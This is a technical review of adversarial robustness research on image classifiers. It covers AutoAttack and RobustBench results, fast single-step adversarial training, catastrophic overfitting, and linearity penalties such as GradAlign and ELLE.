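Researchers usually choose the attack used to test their own defence, and a poor choice makes the defence look more robust than it is. To remove this choice, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined four attacks with fixed settings into a test called AutoAttack.

Two of the four are versions of PGD that set their own step size. They start with steps of twice the radius and check their progress at fixed intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the objective, or the best value has stopped improving, they halve the step size and continue from the best point so far. One version raises the cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which in its basic form is

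$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The ratio is positive when the network misclassifies the image.

The DLR's denominator avoids the rounding problem that Brendel and Bethge found in saturated networks. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct, the DLR is −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 makes the gradient of the cross-entropy round to zero but leaves the DLR unchanged. One CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 79.7% under the cross-entropy version of the attack, but 41.2% under a DLR version that targeted nine wrong classes in turn.

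The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, rather than the worst perturbation in the ball. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead makes random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries. AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified if any of the four succeeds.

Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published networks without random components. Accuracy fell below the published figure for all but one, by more than 10 points in 13 cases. The exception was LLR:

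| CIFAR-10 network | Published robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| LLR, 40 layers | 52.81% | 52.84% |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| CURE, wide network | 41.4% | 38.50% |

The LLR figure held up because Qin and colleagues had already used an attack with far more gradient steps than AutoAttack. The results of the individual attacks also showed no sign of gradient masking. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, left the LLR network with 60.0% accuracy, so it was less effective than the gradient-based attacks. Masked gradients can reverse this order. On a network that passes on only the strongest activations in each layer, Square Attack left 20.4% accuracy, while the gradient-based cross-entropy attack left 40.0%.

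AutoAttack also reversed the ranking of LLR and the original TRADES network, but the two are effectively tied, since the gap is only a quarter of a percentage point and the TRADES test used a very slightly smaller radius. Croce and Hein did not test the ImageNet version of LLR. The accuracy of the one ImageNet network they tested at radius 4/255 fell from a published 33.4% to 27.6%, so LLR's 47.0% might also fall under their attack.

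### Robust accuracy in 2026

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. It also records the lowest accuracy found by any other attack, since testing some defences requires an attack tailored to them. In April 2026, LLR ranked 69th of 99 entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with its accuracy still at 52.84%.

The top entry, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), has a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked it first in June 2026. The entry is a very large network trained with 300 million synthetic images, about 6,000 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set.

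MeanSparse scores higher under plain AutoAttack, at 75.28%. It adds an operation to an adversarially trained network that removes small variations in the network's features. The operation also disrupts the gradients, and an attack that replaces it with a smoother one in the backward pass lowers the score to 73.10%. Brendel and Bethge used much the same technique to attack saturated networks in 2017.

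Other entries on RobustBench help to separate the sources of progress:

- **Network size.** *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) trained several networks with a million synthetic images. Robust accuracy rose from 56.7% for an 18-layer network to 60.7% for a wide one with 28 layers and 64.2% for a still wider one with 70.
- **Synthetic images.** *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024) reached 57.1% without synthetic images, and 67.7% with 20 million of them and a network of similar size.

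The best entry that lists no synthetic images or other extra data reaches 58.1%. LLR is about 5 points below that entry and 21 below the top one. Most of the gap between LLR and the top entry therefore seems to come from more data and larger networks, although training methods have also improved.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 62.1% as the highest accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet at 4/255. The network, MeanSparse applied to the large vision transformer Swin-L, has a clean accuracy of 78.8%. The 62.1% figure may be somewhat too high, because a tailored attack lowered MeanSparse's accuracy on CIFAR-10. It is 15 points above LLR's result, but the attacks, test images and architectures all differ.

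Architecture and training both contributed to this progress. *EasyRobust* (2025) found that adversarially trained vision transformers were more robust than convolutional networks. Singh, Croce and Hein raised robustness by training for longer, randomly altering the training images more heavily and using a convolutional first stage. The robust Swin-L in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) was adversarially trained for 300 epochs, about three times as many as the LLR network.

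Robust networks still lose accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet networks with ordinary networks of the same architecture and found that the robust ones were on average 8.5 points less accurate. He notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may miss more recent advances.

None of the ten highest CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench penalises departures from linearity. LLR appears to be the highest entry that does. A later penalty for single-step training ranks 80th, with 43.9% robust accuracy on a much smaller network, and CURE ranks 87th. But no entry combines LLR with a very large network and millions of synthetic images, so we cannot tell from these rankings whether the penalty would still help in that setting. It might add little, because adversarial training with enough attack steps already makes the loss nearly linear.

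## Can a linearity penalty make single-step training reliable?

LLR made networks fairly robust with two search steps but failed with one, and every weight update needed double backpropagation. Soon afterwards, *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reported that training on a single FGSM step can work after all if the step starts from a random point.

### A random start

Wong and colleagues got the idea from "free" adversarial training, which uses each batch several times in a row and updates the weights and the perturbation with the same backward pass. The perturbation then carries over to the next batch. A perturbation made for one set of images has no obvious value for another, so they suspected that it helped simply because the attack no longer started at the original image. They therefore chose a random starting point for each image and took one step from there:

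$$\delta = \Pi\big(\eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x+\eta))\big)$$

Each entry of $\eta$ is a random number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, and $\Pi$ clips the result to the ball. Tramèr and colleagues had also trained with a random first step, but that step changed every pixel value by the same fixed amount.

The table gives results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. The PGD attack took 50 steps from each of ten random starts.

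| Starting point in training | Step size | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Training with seven-step PGD | – | 82.5% | 50.7% |

The best single-step network was 4.6 points less robust than the PGD network but took 12 minutes to train instead of 69. Wong and colleagues also reported reaching 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes, compared with 83 hours for the original code of Mądry and colleagues. Most of that speedup came from a better learning rate schedule, lower-precision arithmetic and a smaller network, which together cut PGD training to 17 minutes. Switching from PGD to a single step reduced the time by less than a factor of three.

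On ImageNet at 4/255, single-step training gave 30.2% accuracy under PGD after 12 hours, and free adversarial training gave 31.1% after 52 hours. Wong and colleagues also computed the exact robustness of two small MNIST networks at radius 0.1 to rule out gradient masking. The single-step network was provably robust on 96.8% of images and the PGD network on 96.7%. This is strong evidence, but MNIST is an easy task, and exact verification was too slow for the larger networks.

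### A sudden collapse

The network trained with a random start and a step of 16/255 ended with zero robust accuracy. Wong and colleagues found that such networks become fairly robust early in training and then suddenly lose all their robustness, even on the training images. They called this catastrophic overfitting. Stopping training just before the collapse left this network with 40.4% robust accuracy but only 70.9% clean accuracy, because training was far from finished.

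Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one collapse in detail. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255, and the collapse came around epoch 23:

| Measured on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Cosine similarity of the gradients at an image and at a random point in the ball | 0.95 | 0.05 |

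Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so a single FGSM step found nearly the worst perturbation. Within an epoch, the gradient at the image became almost unrelated to the gradients at nearby points. The network had reached the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described, in which the training attack no longer finds the adversarial examples.

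Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse at 10/255 in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, so it does not require a deep network. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which responds to differences between neighbouring pixels and so amplifies noise. A little random noise then switched on many ReLUs that were off for the clean image, which changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised the cosine similarity from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. They could not find individual filters responsible in deep networks.

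### Why the random start helps

Plain FGSM training uses only the corners of the cube of permitted perturbations. Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by adding perturbations from the interior. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with PGD but moved every final perturbation to a corner. Its robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so a network can become robust without training on interior perturbations.

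They proposed instead that the random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. For an image with $d$ pixel values, its average squared Euclidean length is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2 = d\left(-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}\right)$$

The expected squared length of the perturbation is $d\epsilon^2$ for plain FGSM. With a random start and the step of $1.25\epsilon$ that Wong and colleagues recommended, it is $0.79\,d\epsilon^2$, so a pixel value typically changes by about 7/255 instead of 8/255. The error of a first-order Taylor expansion grows roughly with the squared length, so it should fall by about a fifth. With a step of $2\epsilon$, every pixel value ends at its limit wherever it started, which makes the perturbation as long as in plain FGSM. This is the setting in which training collapsed in the experiments of Wong and colleagues.

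If the length of the perturbation is what matters, plain FGSM with a smaller step should work as well as FGSM with a random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with a step of 7/255 and no randomness, stopping early if necessary, and got 45.4% robust accuracy at 8/255. Under the same conditions, FGSM with a random start got 45.6%, and FGSM with the full step got 36.4%.

The random start only postpones the collapse. It raised the largest radius at which training avoided collapse from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was again zero. Longer training also brings the collapse back. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start delayed it from epoch 20 to epoch 70.

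*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers a different explanation, that the random start helps a network recover from a collapse. In its main test, the network trained with plain FGSM but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever it collapsed. It collapsed and recovered several times and still ended up robust without a random start. This shows that a network can recover, but not that recovery is the main benefit of the random start, since a shorter perturbation would also make collapses less frequent.

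### GradAlign

Using a smaller step protects the network over a smaller radius. Andriushchenko and Flammarion wanted to keep the full step, so they trained the network to keep its gradients aligned across the ball. Their penalty, GradAlign, is

$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(x),\; \nabla_x \ell(x+\eta)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is again a random point in the ball. The penalty is 0 if the two gradients point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Training adds it to the FGSM loss, with a weight of 0.2 in Teymourian and colleagues' comparison.

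GradAlign's penalty depends only on the gradient's direction, whereas the differences that LLR and CURE penalise depend on its size. A steep, perfectly linear loss therefore has a GradAlign penalty of zero. Training on the FGSM examples has to make the loss less steep, and GradAlign helps by keeping the FGSM step close to the worst perturbation.

In the earlier one-pixel example of masking, CURE's penalty is zero. The slope is −0.1 at the image and 4.9 to the right of 0.2, so GradAlign gives its maximum penalty of 2 whenever its random point falls to the right of 0.2, which happens 40% of the time. LLR searches for the worst point, whereas GradAlign samples one at random, so in a high-dimensional ball GradAlign measures typical nonlinearity and could miss a rare sharp bend.

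GradAlign prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every radius up to 16/255, and in further tests at 24/255 and 32/255. On house numbers, it prevented the collapse up to 12/255. It also worked when training lasted 200 epochs. Free adversarial training and two-step PGD training both collapsed at the larger radii. At CIFAR-10 radii up to 6/255, however, all the methods did about equally well, so the penalty added little.

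GradAlign's penalty needs double backpropagation, which made training take about three times as long as with FGSM alone. PGD training with five steps should take about as long as GradAlign, since it computes three times as many gradients as FGSM training.

On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, so GradAlign was unnecessary. At 6/255, FGSM training with a random start collapsed after three epochs but plain FGSM training did not, the reverse of what happened on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not repeat the run with many random seeds, so this difference may be due to chance.

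### Testing linearity with three points

Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, found a way to penalise nonlinearity without using the input gradient. If a function is linear, its value at any point between two others is the weighted average of its values at those two. Their method, ELLE, draws two random points $x_a$ and $x_b$ in the ball and a random number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, then penalises

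$$\big|\ell(x_c)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(x_a)-\alpha\,\ell(x_b)\big|^2, \qquad x_c=(1-\alpha)x_a+\alpha x_b$$

In the one-pixel example, suppose the two points are −0.6 and 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The losses there are 0.26 and 4.1, which average 2.18, but the loss at the midpoint, 0.2, is only 0.18. The gap is 2.0, and the penalty is its square, 4.0. If both points fall on the same side of the bend, the penalty is zero.

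For a smooth loss, the gap is approximately

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\,\big|(x_a-x_b)^\top H\,(x_a-x_b)\big|$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at $x_c$. ELLE therefore penalises curvature along random directions, but it only needs the values of the loss at three extra points. The optimiser can then differentiate those values with respect to the weights in the ordinary way. The extra points take up more memory.

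An adaptive version, ELLE-A, leaves the penalty off at the start of training. Whenever the gap rises more than two standard deviations above its average so far, ELLE-A sets the penalty to full strength and then lets it decay. Abad Rocamora and colleagues designed it this way because FGSM training works well for many epochs without a penalty.

On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, training took 5.1 minutes with FGSM, 6.3 with ELLE and 15.9 with GradAlign. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack:

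| Training | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLE | 80.1% | 42.8% | 59.7% | 18.3% |
| ELLE-A | 79.8% | 44.3% | 59.2% | 18.0% |
| GradAlign | 80.5% | 44.7% | 44.4% | 17.5% |
| CURE | 77.7% | 43.6% | 52.5% | 18.3% |
| LLR with a random point | 75.0% | 42.2% | 42.8% | 16.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.1% | 47.0% | 59.6% | 24.8% |

The LLR row is not a fair test of LLR, because Abad Rocamora and colleagues replaced its search for the largest gap with a random point to save time. All five penalties prevented a complete collapse, but none made single-step training match ten-step PGD training. The best was 2.3 points behind at 8/255 and 6.5 points behind at 16/255. At 16/255, GradAlign's clean accuracy varied much more between runs than ELLE's, with a standard deviation of 15 points compared with 0.2.

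### A penalty at the attacked image

*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (Li and Yu, 2022) had earlier proposed SEAT, which penalises the same gap as LLR but finds the perturbation with a single step from a random start. That step increases the sum of the penalty and a margin loss, which compares the correct class's logit with the highest logit among the wrong classes. The weight update then reduces the sum of the cross-entropy at the perturbed image and the penalty. A variant adds "flooding", which pushes the training loss back up when it falls below a chosen level.

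Differentiating this penalty exactly would require double backpropagation, as with LLR. Yet an epoch took 1.5 minutes with SEAT, compared with 1.3 for FGSM and 3.3 for GradAlign. The small difference between SEAT and FGSM suggests that SEAT's weight updates avoid most of the second differentiation, perhaps by treating the input gradient as a constant.

With flooding, SEAT reached 45.8% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 44.1% for GradAlign and 46.4% for TRADES. Li and Yu report that SEAT matched ten-step training with 3% of the computation, but part of this reduction comes from training for 30 epochs instead of 100. Each SEAT epoch took about a ninth as long as a TRADES epoch.

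When Li and Yu removed the linearity penalty, accuracy fell to 42.2% but the network did not collapse. The penalty therefore improved robustness in this experiment but was not needed to prevent collapse, at least over 30 epochs. Their theoretical argument for the penalty is weak because it assumes the error of the Taylor expansion is negligible in order to bound that error.

Some of the test results are also hard to reconcile. The PGD-trained network has 43.4% accuracy under AutoAttack but 37.9% under Square Attack alone. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, so accuracy under AutoAttack should be no higher than under Square Attack if both attacks used the same network and settings. The discrepancy is larger for the network trained with a random start, which has 41.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and 0% under Square Attack. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) later published SEAT in a journal as *Revisiting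 single-step adversarial training for robustness and generalization*.

### More noise instead of a penalty

*Make Some Noise* introduced N-FGSM, which has no linearity penalty. It adds random noise drawn from a ball larger than the permitted one, typically with twice the radius, then takes an FGSM step from the noisy image. It treats the noise as data augmentation rather than as part of the attack, so it does not clip the result back to the permitted ball.

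N-FGSM prevents the collapse in many settings where plain FGSM fails, even though its perturbations can be longer. If the noise has radius $2\epsilon$ and the FGSM step has size $\epsilon$, the total perturbation is typically about 1.5 times as long as in plain FGSM. Shortening the perturbation is therefore only one of the ways randomness can delay the collapse.

N-FGSM also compares well with the linearity penalties. On the 18-layer network at 16/255, Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured 20.6% accuracy under AutoAttack for N-FGSM, two points more than for ELLE. Its weakness is that it can still collapse at larger radii or in longer training. They trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and tested it with 20-step PGD:

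| Radius | N-FGSM | ELLE |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 41.9% | 39.4% |
| 16/255 | 13.8% | 18.8% |
| 26/255 | 0.0% | 14.3% |

N-FGSM was more robust at the usual radius, but on the house-number images with the long training schedule it collapsed at radii of 8/255 and above, while ELLE never did. Combining the two methods prevented the collapse in all these settings. On ImageNet at 8/255, the combination reached 14.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 13.3% for N-FGSM and 12.4% for ELLE-A. Its clean accuracy was lower than N-FGSM's, at 38.0% compared with 43.3%.

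Extra noise seems to be the better choice for short training at common radii, since it doesn't require computing a penalty. A linearity penalty is more useful when the radius is large, training is long, or nobody will check the network for a collapse.

### Causing a collapse on purpose

GradAlign and ELLE keep the loss linear but do not explain why it becomes nonlinear. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, looked for the reason in the data. To each CIFAR-10 image $x$ with label $y$, they added a pattern that identified its class:

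$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y)$$

Every entry of $v(y)$ is 1 or −1, so the pattern changes each pixel value by $\beta$. They then trained with plain FGSM at radii of 4/255 and 6/255, where training on the original images does not collapse.

If $\beta$ was much smaller than $\epsilon$, the network did not use the patterns and became about as robust as when trained on the original images. If $\beta$ was much larger, the patterns alone allowed robust classification because an attacker could not erase them. When $\beta$ was close to $\epsilon$, training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero. The effect also appeared on other datasets, on a wider network and with a Euclidean limit on the attack.

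Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues then tested which information each network used. With $\beta$ = 8/255 and $\epsilon$ = 6/255, they gave the networks images without patterns and images with the pattern of a different class. An ordinarily trained network relied almost entirely on the patterns. A PGD-trained network used both the patterns and the original content of the images. The FGSM-trained network also used both until it collapsed around epoch 8, and then relied on the patterns alone.

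Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also found that the curvature of the loss rose steeply before the collapse in both FGSM and PGD training. Under PGD it soon levelled off, but under FGSM it kept rising until it was about 100 times as high. They concluded that the network becomes more nonlinear to combine the simple patterns with the more complex content. Once the loss is so curved that FGSM fails, training no longer requires robustness, and the network can return to the simple patterns.

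In a control experiment, they removed from each image everything that overlapped with the injected patterns, so the network did not need to combine the two. Curvature stayed low, and none of the settings they tested caused a collapse. This supports their explanation, although removing part of each image also changes the task in other ways.

The same may happen with unaltered photographs. Curvature followed a similar course on the original CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where FGSM training collapses on its own. Removing fine detail from the images prevented that collapse and gave 47.0% robust accuracy, close to the 49.7% from PGD training on the same images. At 16/255, the network collapsed even with fine detail removed, so fine detail cannot be the only kind of feature responsible.

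GradAlign and N-FGSM both prevented the induced collapse, though sometimes only at higher strength. Increasing the strength of either method also lowered curvature. N-FGSM may therefore work partly by making the loss more linear, even though it does not measure linearity.

### What the network learns from the attack

He et al., who had shown that collapsed networks can predict labels from FGSM perturbations, describe the collapse as "self-fitting", in which some channels learn to recognise information in the perturbation and dominate the channels that recognise the image. *Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) also reports that the collapse came with large differences between the activations for clean and attacked images, concentrated in a few channels. It concludes that attacks on these networks obscure the image's features with strong activations elsewhere, rather than destroying those features.

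*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern in the training images and the network learns to respond to that trigger instead of the content. In single-step training, the FGSM perturbation would be the trigger. The paper treats both as cases of "trigger overfitting", along with training on datasets altered to prevent useful learning.

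These accounts are compatible with the loss no longer being locally linear. If a network detects the FGSM perturbation, its loss is low at the FGSM example but can still be high elsewhere in the ball. This could not happen if the loss were linear, because FGSM would then find its highest point in the ball.

The thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) examines individual training images instead, and calls an adversarial example abnormal if the attack step *lowers* its loss. A step along the sign of the gradient never lowers a linear loss. A few abnormal examples appear before the collapse, while the network as a whole still seems robust. The remedy, AAER, penalises how much these examples change during the attack. According to the thesis, this eliminates the collapse with negligible extra computation. The method first appeared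 in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (2024).

You and Lee replace the loss at the attacked image with their quadratic upper bound, which grows when an attack changes the logits in either direction. Take a two-class network with a margin of 2 and a misdirected attack that raises the margin to 5 by changing the two logits by equal and opposite amounts. The cross-entropy falls from 0.127 to 0.007, so ordinary adversarial training would barely adjust the network. The upper bound is 0.894, so training on it would still penalise the change. But if the attack leaves the logits unchanged, the bound equals the ordinary loss, and training misses any worse perturbation elsewhere.

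SORA, from Teymourian and colleagues, instead uses second-order information in the attack itself, which could help the attack account for changes in the gradient. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to a gradual change in the weights. This would fit the four-filter network, where the edge detector's weights grew much larger than those of the other filters. It would also fit the degenerate minimum, where the training loss is low even though the network is not robust.

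### Does lost linearity cause the collapse?

A collapse always involves some loss of linearity, because FGSM always finds the worst perturbation when the loss is exactly linear. But a network can lose some linearity without collapsing, as long as the gradient still leads to a sufficiently bad perturbation. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) found that in a simple network, high local linearity may be sufficient to prevent the collapse but is not necessary.

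Abnormal examples and rising curvature appear before the collapse, as do the diverging gradients that Teymourian and colleagues measured. This order is evidence that the loss of linearity is not only a consequence of the collapse. But an earlier change in the network could be causing both the nonlinearity and the loss of robustness.

Experiments that change linearity directly provide better evidence. Adding GradAlign or ELLE to FGSM training prevents the collapse, although a constant penalty might do so by restricting which features the network learns. ELLE-A is more informative because its penalty starts at zero and rises to full strength only when the loss suddenly becomes less linear. Applying the penalty at those moments was enough to prevent the collapse at 8/255, so the sudden loss of linearity is very probably one of its causes.

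The curvature that makes FGSM fail also grows as a result of that failure. In PGD training, the attack still finds high-loss points as curvature rises, and training on them keeps the curvature in check. Once FGSM no longer finds such points, the training loss stops penalising further curvature. This feedback would explain why a gradual change ends in a collapse within a single epoch.

What starts the process is less certain. The experiments with injected patterns show that a conflict between simple and robust features *can* start it, and the control experiment suggests that this happens only when the network combines the two. The evidence for ordinary photographs is more indirect, and the same image filter fails at 16/255, which suggests that the features involved depend on the radius.
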